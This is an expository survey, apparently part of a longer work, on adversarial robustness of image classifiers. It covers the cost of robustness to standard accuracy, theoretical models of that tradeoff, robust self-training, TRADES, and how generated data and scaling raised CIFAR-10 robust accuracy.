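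The vote would have to make up for that, and it can only do so if the networks fail on different altered images. Measurements by Devvrit and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. They attacked the two networks in each pair separately and measured the cosine between the resulting image changes, where 1 again means identical directions. The cosine averaged 0.49 for two networks trained with TRADES from different random starts, and 0.20 for a TRADES network and one trained with plain PGD.

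## Whether robustness costs standard accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unmodified inputs than ordinary networks. This lower accuracy can decide whether anyone uses them, because a car's camera, for example, records far more ordinary road signs than altered ones.

### The measured cost

Bunzel measured how much standard accuracy the 186 models in the VanillaBench comparison lose. The table gives the average loss in percentage points relative to three references: the best ordinary classifier on record, the median ordinary classifier in public rankings, and an ordinary network of the same or a related design. The last column includes only identical designs, with the number of models in brackets.

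| Setting | Models | Best ordinary | Median ordinary | Matched design | Identical design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for a normally trained WideResNet-70-16 and instead used the smaller WideResNet-40-8's CIFAR-10 accuracy of 95.34 percent.

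Bunzel's matched comparison probably overstates the accuracy gap for CIFAR-100. The most robust model has 75.13 percent standard accuracy on that dataset, and the reported gap of 20.21 points implies that its match has 95.34 percent. That is the same as the reference accuracy for CIFAR-10, but a comparable ordinary network has only 80.75 percent on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point gap between models with identical designs is a safer estimate.

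The comparison can also understate the loss in standard accuracy. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting used extra training data, while some reference accuracies come from the papers that introduced each design.

Training one design at several budgets avoids these problems. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) report that a CIFAR-10 network reached 92.2 percent standard accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6 percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.5 percent at 4/255 and 79.6 percent at 8/255. At the largest budget, training on half clean and half attacked images raised standard accuracy from 79.6 to 84.7 percent but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9 to 37.6 percent.

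A network can become robust to some changes without losing standard accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Its accuracy under the worst such change rose from 0.2 to 73.9 percent, and its standard accuracy rose from 94.6 to 95.0 percent.

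The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy can also depend on details of training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.3 lowered standard accuracy on MNIST from 99.3 to 97.4 percent. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that it raised standard accuracy on the same dataset, and they attribute the difference to better starting weights.

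### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argue that part of the loss in standard accuracy may be unavoidable. In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, so each one is only weakly correlated with the label when η is small.

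With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 percent of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the other class. The sign of the average then matches the label only 0.13 percent of the time. The same attack cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is always 1 or −1.

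Every accurate classifier has this problem, and the proof is short. Let α be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature matches the label, and let β be its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature does not, both averaged over the two classes. The standard error is then δ = pα + (1 − p)β.

1. The attacker shifts the weak features by 2η, which gives them exactly the distribution they have in class −y.
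2. If the first feature matched y, the attacked input now looks like a clean input of class −y with a misleading first feature. The classifier answers y, which is correct here, at the rate at which it gets those clean inputs wrong. That rate is β.
3. If the first feature did not match y, the attacked input looks like a clean input of class −y with a matching first feature. The classifier answers y at rate α.

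Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pβ + (1 − p)α. Because p is at least 1/2,

$$p\beta+(1-p)\alpha\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\beta+p\alpha\big]=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

and the robust accuracy can be no higher. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1 percent standard error has at most 19 percent robust accuracy. With 4 percent standard error the limit is 76 percent. At 5 percent it reaches 95 percent, which a classifier achieves by using the first feature alone.

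The tradeoff depends on how the classifier responds when the first feature disagrees with the rest. In clean data, the first feature is almost always wrong when they disagree, but under attack it is right 95 percent of the time. More data cannot resolve this, because the bound applies even to a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution. The bound requires an attack budget of at least 2η, so that the attacker can fully reverse the weak features.

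### Features with unequal noise

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that a conflict between robustness and standard accuracy also persists with unlimited data for linear transformers, which lack the usual nonlinear step in attention. The model receives clean labelled examples of a new task along with the input to classify, and adapts to the task without changing its weights.

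After adversarial training on many tasks, a deep enough linear transformer approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks. Ordinary training generally does not achieve this, even with infinitely many tasks and examples. But adversarial training can lower standard accuracy, even with unlimited data.

The best weights for each goal explain why. The classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ (up to a rotation that differs between tasks) and covariance Σ. The weights Σ⁻¹μ minimize standard error, and the weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ minimize robust error against ℓ2 perturbations, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the perturbation budget.

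Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05. The best weights for clean inputs are 4 and 80, because the second feature varies much less, even though its mean is smaller. These weights give a standard error of about 0.0004 percent, but a robust error of 82 percent at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. The best robust weights are about 3.1 and 2.6, which give 1.0 percent standard error and 6.1 percent robust error. If both features had the same variance, the two sets of weights would be proportional, and standard and robust accuracy would not conflict.

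Kumano also trained ordinary transformers on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 percent and raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 percent. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0 to 74.6 percent, but this could be due to chance because the standard deviations across the five runs were nearly 4 points.

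### Distances between classes in real images

Both theoretical models assume classes that overlap. If the classes of real photographs are far enough apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the classes are that far apart by finding the closest pair of images with different labels in each of four datasets. All distances in the table are ℓ∞, on a scale from 0 to 1.

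| Data | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones such as "dog" and "bird". The team excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images from this dataset and SVHN. Every remaining distance is more than twice the budget. On MNIST, this still holds at a budget of 0.3 but not at 0.4.

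The existence proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r. The altered image is then less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances give r = 0.106, more than three times the largest change usually allowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

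That conclusion assumes that the images in the datasets represent all images of each class. The human tests on MNIST showed that some digits change class within a budget of 0.3, even though no two images of different classes in the dataset are that close. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

Even when the robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. The proof uses distances to every possible image of a class, but a learner has only the training images. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a truck than to any training image of a cat. Separation also does not guarantee that the labels follow a pattern. If someone labelled widely spaced images at random, the classes would still be separated, but no algorithm could predict the label of a new image.

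*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the same distinction in a theorem titled "No Free Robustness". As in the grid example of Li and colleagues, the label can be read from a single input value, so a classifier with perfect standard accuracy is easy to learn. A classifier with 100 percent robust accuracy also exists, but finding it may require learning a much harder pattern in the other values.

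Tsipras and colleagues also reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Robust training stops networks from using these features, which may lower accuracy even if an accurate robust classifier exists.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the immediate problem is generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8 percent of clean training images correctly but only 83.5 percent of clean test images, compared with 93.8 percent for an ordinary network. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised standard accuracy to 85.2 percent and left robust accuracy at about 43 percent. On SVHN, dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.7 to 93.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.2 to 57.9 percent.

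Excessive smoothing may contribute too. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) found that larger training budgets make most layers respond more evenly to changes in every direction. This dampens both attacks and the differences between classes, so more test images end up close to the decision boundary, and some fall just on the wrong side. As the budget grew, the generalization gap in the loss shrank but accuracy still fell, so a wider gap cannot be the whole explanation at large budgets.

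### A straight line and a staircase

With limited data, training for robustness can lower standard accuracy even when the ideal predictor is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) show this with a task of predicting a number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie slightly above or below a whole number. The correct output is the whole number nearest the input, plus a little noise, so the true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. An attacker can move an input only within its step, which never changes the correct output.

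A straight line is almost right everywhere, and ordinary training finds it from a few examples. Adversarial training also requires the prediction to stay constant around each training input, so with few examples the predictor becomes an irregular staircase that is wrong at whole numbers missing from the training set. This problem disappears once the data include all the whole numbers, and adversarial training eventually has the lower standard error.

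The loss in this problem is convex, so an optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The extra error therefore comes entirely from having too little data. If the true function is flat instead of a staircase, the robust solution is also the simplest one, and adversarial training lowers standard error at every sample size tested.

The 2020 paper shows the same effect in linear regression. Suppose the true weights of the first two inputs are 4 and 0, and the only training example gives no information about either. A learner that fits the data with the smallest possible weights sets both to 0. Adding a correctly labelled example in which both inputs equal 1 forces the two weights to sum to 4. The learner then sets both to 2, which halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error of 2 in the second.

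This can help or hurt, depending on the data the model is later tested on. The expected squared error rises from 16 to 44 if the average squares of the two inputs are 1 and 10, but falls from 16 to 8 if both are 1. Adversarial training similarly adds correctly labelled altered examples, which can raise the error in the same way until there are enough examples to determine all the weights.

### Conflicts that more data can and cannot remove

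*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example of a permanent conflict between robustness and standard accuracy. Inputs lie on a line, and the label alternates between consecutive intervals of length ε. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε can always reach a neighbouring interval, so the perfect classifier has 100 percent robust error, while a constant classifier has 50 percent. The conflict exists only because the attack changes the input's true class while the error measure keeps the original label.

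| Source of the conflict | With unlimited data |
|---|---|
| The attacker can reverse many weak but useful features | Remains |
| Classes overlap and features have unequal noise | Remains |
| The true class changes within the budget | Remains if errors refer to the original label |
| The model is too simple to be both accurate and robust | Remains until someone uses a richer model |
| The robust function is more complex than a good approximation to it | Disappears |
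| By chance, a useful feature looks weaker than the budget | Disappears, sometimes after growing first |

The last row refers to the linear model of Chen and colleagues at budgets smaller than the true signal. On CIFAR-10, the loss of standard accuracy is probably not caused by the model being too simple, because adversarially trained networks can reach 100 percent standard and robust accuracy on the training images.

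It is less clear which of the other conflicts affect real photographs. On subsets of CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found in 2019 that the loss of standard accuracy shrank as the number of training images grew, at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. They extrapolate that enough data would eliminate the loss. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that with ℓ2 attacks on several datasets, adversarial training helped standard accuracy or did little harm when there were few examples, and reduced it only when there were more.

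Both patterns are compatible with a cost that first grows and then shrinks. Neither experiment used more labelled images than the datasets contain, so they cannot show whether the cost would reach zero with more. The classifiers trained only on faint, reversible patterns in medical images show that useful features of the kind Tsipras and colleagues assume do exist, but they don't show that the remaining features would be insufficient with enough data.

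### Robust self-training

If too few examples cause the cost, unlabelled images can help. Robust self-training, a method from several 2019 papers, uses them in three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a standard loss and a robust loss on each.

The ordinary classifier usually labels clean inputs correctly, and its labels keep the new network close to the ordinary classifier's predictions where there are no labelled examples. In the staircase problem, 1,000 unlabelled inputs were enough to bring the robust predictor's standard error down to about that of ordinary training.

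In the 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear regression without noise: after robust self-training, the standard error is never higher than that of the ordinary predictor that supplied the labels, and the robust error equals the standard error. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and attacks that never change the correct output. It does not cover classification with overlapping classes, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

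On CIFAR-10, the 2020 paper used 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy without extra images | Standard accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy cost | 7.9 points | 4.6 points |

Robust accuracy improved as well. An ordinary network can also use the extra images, so comparing 91.8 percent with the ordinary network's original 95.2 percent overstates the gain in standard accuracy. On equal data, robust self-training removed a little over 40 percent of the loss in standard accuracy. At small budgets it did better, with lower standard error than ordinary training on the labelled images alone.

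Both losses on the unlabelled images matter. A related method that only trains the model to make the same prediction before and after an attack had 83.2 percent standard accuracy with the same extra images, lower than adversarial training achieved without them.

### Choosing the balance during training

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets an engineer choose how much standard accuracy to give up. It splits robust error into two parts:

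$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Robust error is the sum of standard error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 12.7 percent standard error and 54.2 percent robust error, so its boundary error was 41.5 percent. This equation alone does not imply that robustness conflicts with standard accuracy, because standard error and boundary error can both be zero.

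For two classes with labels 1 and −1, TRADES minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{z\in U(x)}\phi\big(f(x)f(z)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here f gives a score whose sign is the predicted label, and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second does not depend on the true label and penalizes the network if an attack changes its score too much. A small λ puts more weight on stability. In the example with alternating intervals, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier and a very small λ leads to the constant classifier.

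Putting more weight on stability does not always increase robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 3, which lowered standard accuracy from 92.3 to 90.8 percent and raised robust accuracy from 79.9 to 82.3 percent. Raising it to 6 lowered standard accuracy to 88.9 percent, while robust accuracy stayed at about 82 percent.

An engineer can also vary the strength of the attack from image to image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the budget to a tenth for these images hardly affected the CIFAR-10 network's robustness and improved its standard accuracy. Making the same reduction for all the other images greatly weakened robustness.

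This suggests that full-strength attacks on the most vulnerable images complicate the decision boundary without protecting new images. Earlier researchers disagreed on this point, and some gave such images extra weight. Wang and colleagues use weaker attacks on these images. They also blend two attacked versions of an image and train the network to give the blend a matching mixture of its predictions for the unattacked versions. They report better combinations of standard and robust accuracy than 14 competing methods. This is progress on the trade-off, but not evidence that it is gone.

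### Changing the definition

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the conflict to how robust error is usually defined. Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 90 percent, and 60 percent for a slightly altered version. A model that reports these probabilities is as accurate as possible. But the usual training goal penalizes it for giving the two images different probabilities, so the true probabilities are not the best solution under that goal.

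Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error, compares the model's probabilities for an altered input with the true probabilities for that same input. A model whose probabilities match the true ones everywhere then has no error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. The attack still matters because it finds the nearby inputs where the model's probabilities are furthest from the true ones. In a small experiment, training with this definition also made better use of a limited sample.

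The change resembles the error-region definition and has the same main difficulty, which is that nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images. The measured drop in standard accuracy also remains for anyone who needs a model to keep predicting the original label under attack, which is what robust accuracy usually measures.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

To combine robustness with standard accuracy, an engineer can average the class probabilities of a robust network and an ordinary one, with weights of, say, 0.6 and 0.4. At worst, an attacker makes the ordinary network assign probability 1 to a wrong class, which adds 0.4 to that class's average. The correct class still has the highest average if, under every permitted change to the input, the robust network assigns it a probability more than 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percentage points, above that of any other class.

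When the robust network has low confidence on a clean image, the ordinary network can determine the mixture's prediction. Suppose the robust network gives a picture of a dog 40 percent for "dog" and 50 percent for "cat", and the ordinary network gives 95 and 3 percent. An average with 60 percent of the weight on the robust network gives 62 percent for "dog" and about 31 percent for "cat". But an attacker may now succeed on images that the robust network alone would classify correctly by a small margin. The mixture works best when the robust network has high confidence on the images it classifies correctly and low confidence on those it gets wrong.

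MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, builds on this idea without retraining either network. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison, it loses the least standard accuracy, scoring 4.27 points below the best ordinary classifier. It needs two networks for every prediction. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so on their data with p = 0.95, a mixture with 1 percent standard error could not exceed 19 percent robust accuracy.

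## How far more data, generated images and larger models narrow the gap

Since 2017, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 has risen from 44 to nearly 74 percent. Much of that rise came from larger networks and additional training images, first real and later computer-generated. The robust generalization gap must have narrowed too. It can't exceed the robust test error, so for the best network it is at most 26.3 points, about half the 54-point gap of the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues. Public leaderboards don't give the exact gap because they list accuracy only on test images.

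### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows the main steps on the RobustBench leaderboard, with accuracy in percent. Each robust accuracy is either an AutoAttack result or a slightly lower one from the developers' own tests.

| Year | What the training added | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |
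| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images, no extra photographs | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images of higher quality | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Carmon and colleagues took the third step in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, using robust self-training. Gowal and colleagues enlarged the network in 2020 and replaced the extra photographs with generated images in 2021. Their 2021 network showed that generated images could do nearly as well as extra photographs, though it fell just short of the 66.56 percent that another network, trained on extra photographs, had reached that March. Wang, Pang and colleagues then used a better image generator in *Better Diffusion Models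 Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Better training methods have achieved less without additional images. The most robust network whose leaderboard entry lists neither extra photographs nor generated images dates from 2024 and has only 58.09 percent robust accuracy.

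A later method, MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues, raises the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network to 75.28 percent. It sets internal features that lie close to their average to exactly that average, which removes many small adversarial changes. But this step also has a gradient of zero near the average, which can leave an attack without a direction to follow. An attack that uses a smoother function to compute the gradient lowers robust accuracy to 73.10 percent, below that of the unmodified network. Croce and colleagues order the leaderboard by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, so MeanSparse ranks second.

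The correction was much larger for a 2021 network with a component based on differential equations. Its accuracy against AutoAttack was 71.28 percent, which would have remained the record for two more years, but it fell to 64.20 percent once the evaluation included adversarial images made against the network it was built from.

The 73.71 percent is the best result on the leaderboard, but Bunzel notes that the newest model there dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network first. A newer network that nobody has submitted could be more robust. But comparing results from outside the leaderboard requires care. The June paper tests on a quarter of the images, and its scores are about half a point higher than the official ones, nearly the gap between the top two networks.

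Croce and colleagues also limit the leaderboard to networks that generally have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimization while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder to run, so excluding them keeps the comparison reliable. As a result, the leaderboard doesn't cover, for example, a defence that cleans each image with a randomized process before classifying it.

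### Why additional images help

The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows how unlabelled images can make a classifier robust. In the earlier example with 10,000 input values, a classifier built from one labelled example fails on nearly every attacked input but mislabels only about 0.004 percent of clean ones. If it labels nine new clean inputs, the chance of even one mistake is about 0.04 percent, so the average of all ten examples is almost certainly the same as if a person had supplied the labels. The classifier built from that average has a robust error of about 0.4 percent, while the standard error, already near zero, hardly changes.

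Whether extra photographs improve robust accuracy more than standard accuracy depends on how the improvement is measured. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra photographs. The photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, from 57.14 to 65.87 percent, and standard accuracy by 5.8 points, from 85.29 to 91.10 percent. Relative to the initial error, however, standard accuracy improved more, because standard error fell by 39 percent and robust error by 20 percent. The 5.8-point gain in standard accuracy was also larger than the 1.2 points that an ordinary network gained from extra images in an earlier experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues.

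It is less obvious why generated images should help, since a generator trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has no information beyond those images and what its designers built into it. But it can produce plausible images between and around the real ones, and this extra data limits memorization. A network trained on the same 50,000 photographs hundreds of times can memorize them, and late in adversarial training it does. This is much harder when the network is trained on 100 million generated images, each used only once. Its accuracy on each new batch then already measures how well it handles new generated images, and the main remaining question is how closely those images resemble real photographs.

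Generated images can resemble real ones closely enough to replace them in training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million generated images and no real ones, and it reached 71.7 percent robust accuracy on the real test images, higher than the 2023 record.

The quality of generated images seems to matter more than their number at this scale. With the WideResNet-70-16 design, one million generated images gave 64.20 percent robust accuracy in an early 2021 paper, and 100 million gave 66.10 percent later that year. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69 percent with 50 million images from a better generator. These papers also differ in other training details, so the comparison is only approximate. On the same leaderboard, the robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues got with 100 million generated images rose with network size, from 58.50 percent for a ResNet-18 to 63.38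 percent for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10 percent for the WideResNet-70-16.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

To separate these influences, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven versions of the images that differed in quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. It ranged from 35.54 for the worst version to 1.65 for the best. Nearly all of the images appeared only once in training.

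They then fitted a formula to the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower, and it is higher when the images are worse. Worse images also make the second term smaller, because the network gets close to its higher floor with fewer images. The formula predicted the loss well for two sets of images that were not used to fit it. It fitted poorly when the team included the worst images, so they also tried a more complicated formula and reached similar conclusions.

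A second fit, a straight line, converts the loss into robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

For the record network, N is 366 million, D is 500 million including repeats, and the FID is about 1.65. The formula gives a loss of 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of 73.7 percent, which almost exactly matches the network's accuracy against AutoAttack. The match is partly luck, because accuracy against this PGD attack is usually about a point higher than against AutoAttack, and the network's training data also included some real images. But the formula still gives a rough idea of where the remaining 26.3 points of robust error come from.

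| Term in the formula | Loss | Points of robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Floor with perfect images | 0.480 | 10.2 |
| Addition to the floor from imperfect images | 0.081 | 6.1 |
| Limited number of images | 0.075 | 5.6 |
| Limited network size | 0.059 | 4.4 |

The quantity and quality of the data each account for more than network size does. This fits the theorems that robust learning can need more data, although a fitted formula can't show that those theorems describe the cause. Quantity and quality also interact in the formula. With perfect images and everything else unchanged, it gives 78.0 percent, a gain of 4.3 points instead of 6.1.

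Scale alone improves robust accuracy slowly because the exponents are small. Doubling both the network size and the number of images takes four times the computation and adds about 1.5 percentage points. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation and brings robust accuracy to about 78 percent.

### Spending computation well

With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training takes about 7,822 arithmetic operations per weight per image, whereas researchers commonly assume six per weight per word fragment for language models. The figure is higher because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the image and because adversarial training adds the attack. With ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, an update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary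 one. This is slightly less than the number of gradient computations would suggest, because the attack steps skip the gradients for the weights.

Minimizing the loss under this constraint requires increasing the network size and the number of images at nearly the same rate. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.69 percent, while a network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59 percent. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. Shrinking a network below the optimal size initially adds little training computation, only about 10 percent for a network half that size to reach the same loss.

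### The ceiling near 90 percent

As the network and the number of images grow without limit, the loss falls to a floor that depends on image quality. The floor is 0.48 for perfect images, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8 percent, and 0.56 for the best generator in the study, or about 84 percent. With images of FID 6.79, even an unlimited supply would give only about 76 percent, barely above the present record.

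These limits are extrapolations. The lowest loss the formula gives for any network used in the fit is about 0.73, well above 0.48, and the line that converts loss into accuracy may not stay straight down to 0.48. The more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which the same line converts into 87 percent accuracy. Both formulas also describe only WideResNets trained in one particular way. A better design or training method could lower both the floor and the compute needed to approach it.

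With current methods, reaching about 90 percent robust accuracy would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would require 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their record network, and it would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

### People and the attacked images

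A ceiling below 100 percent could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that have no correct answer. To find out which, the same team showed three members of the research group the attacked versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassifies under AutoAttack. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images too. The people had no time limit, marked each answer as high or low confidence, and labelled the clean versions after the attacked ones.

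On average, the people labelled about 64 percent of the attacked images correctly, 25 percent lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled 44 percent correctly. If we assume that people would label all of the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46 percent, close to the ceiling in the formula.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7 percent of the test set. In 39 percent of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. A horse, for example, had turned into a recognizable dog. Many of the others no longer showed any clear object.

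Changes of 8/255 can therefore alter the true class more often than earlier CIFAR-10 experiments with larger budgets suggested. Much of the difference is probably due to which network was attacked. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to a person, but a robust network ignores most of those, so the attack has to change what the image seems to show. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on robust networks were also better at fooling people.

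On such images, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as correct, as with the certified MNIST network, so scores well above 90 percent could indicate excessive invariance. The current record is far below that, and most of the errors are real, since 1,902 of the 2,629 misclassified images were still valid.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people from 90.46 to 96.46 percent. But AutoAttack makes different images for every network, so people would have to label a new set for each one. The procedure also looks for invalid images only among a network's errors, so removing them can raise the score but never lower it, even if the network gave the original label to other images that had lost their class.

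The figure of about 90 percent is a poor estimate of human robustness for other reasons. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they might well have mislabelled some of the 7,371 images they never saw. They also made mistakes on clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of the 10 percent error. Most importantly, the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack that used gradients through a person's visual system would presumably cause more errors, but nobody can compute those gradients. Requiring 90 percent robust accuracy from a network is therefore stricter than requiring it to match people, because the network would face attacks designed for it and the people did not.

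The same problem may affect training. The team shows an image of a horse that the ordinary ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, although its label remained "horse". A network can fit such a label only by learning something false about dogs or by memorizing the image. The number of training images that change this way is unknown, but such changes would be one reason some images are so hard to learn robustly.

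### Training data and larger perturbations

In a September 2025 study, Zimmerli and colleagues examine whether ordinary training on more data also protects a network. They compare 36 published ImageNet classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The six groups of attacks are random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the renditions of ImageNet-R. None of them uses the network's gradients, and the changes may be large and easy to see. The results therefore concern stability under visible changes and don't predict accuracy at 8/255, where networks without adversarial training have almost none.

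The study measures the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change, averaged over the six groups. The fitted trends, in percent, are

$$55.53-3.16\log_{10}(\text{images})\qquad\text{and}\qquad 141.18-13.39\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

Training on ten times as many images lowers the success rate by about 3 percentage points, and making the network ten times larger lowers it by about 13. The trend for images falls from 36 percent at the smallest training set to 23 percent at the largest.

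However, larger networks are usually trained on more data (the correlation is 0.59), so each trend includes part of the other's effect. In a joint fit, the success rate falls by 12.53 points for each tenfold increase in network size but by only 0.46 points for each tenfold increase in data. At a fixed network size, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by about 2 points.

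Data quality may explain part of this weak effect. The most robust network, the largest version of DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3 percent after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The best SigLIP networks nearly matched this after training on about 155 times as many images from the web. Most CLIP networks, also trained on web data, did worse than the trend for their number of images. Among CLIP networks of the same design, though, those with more training data were almost always more robust.

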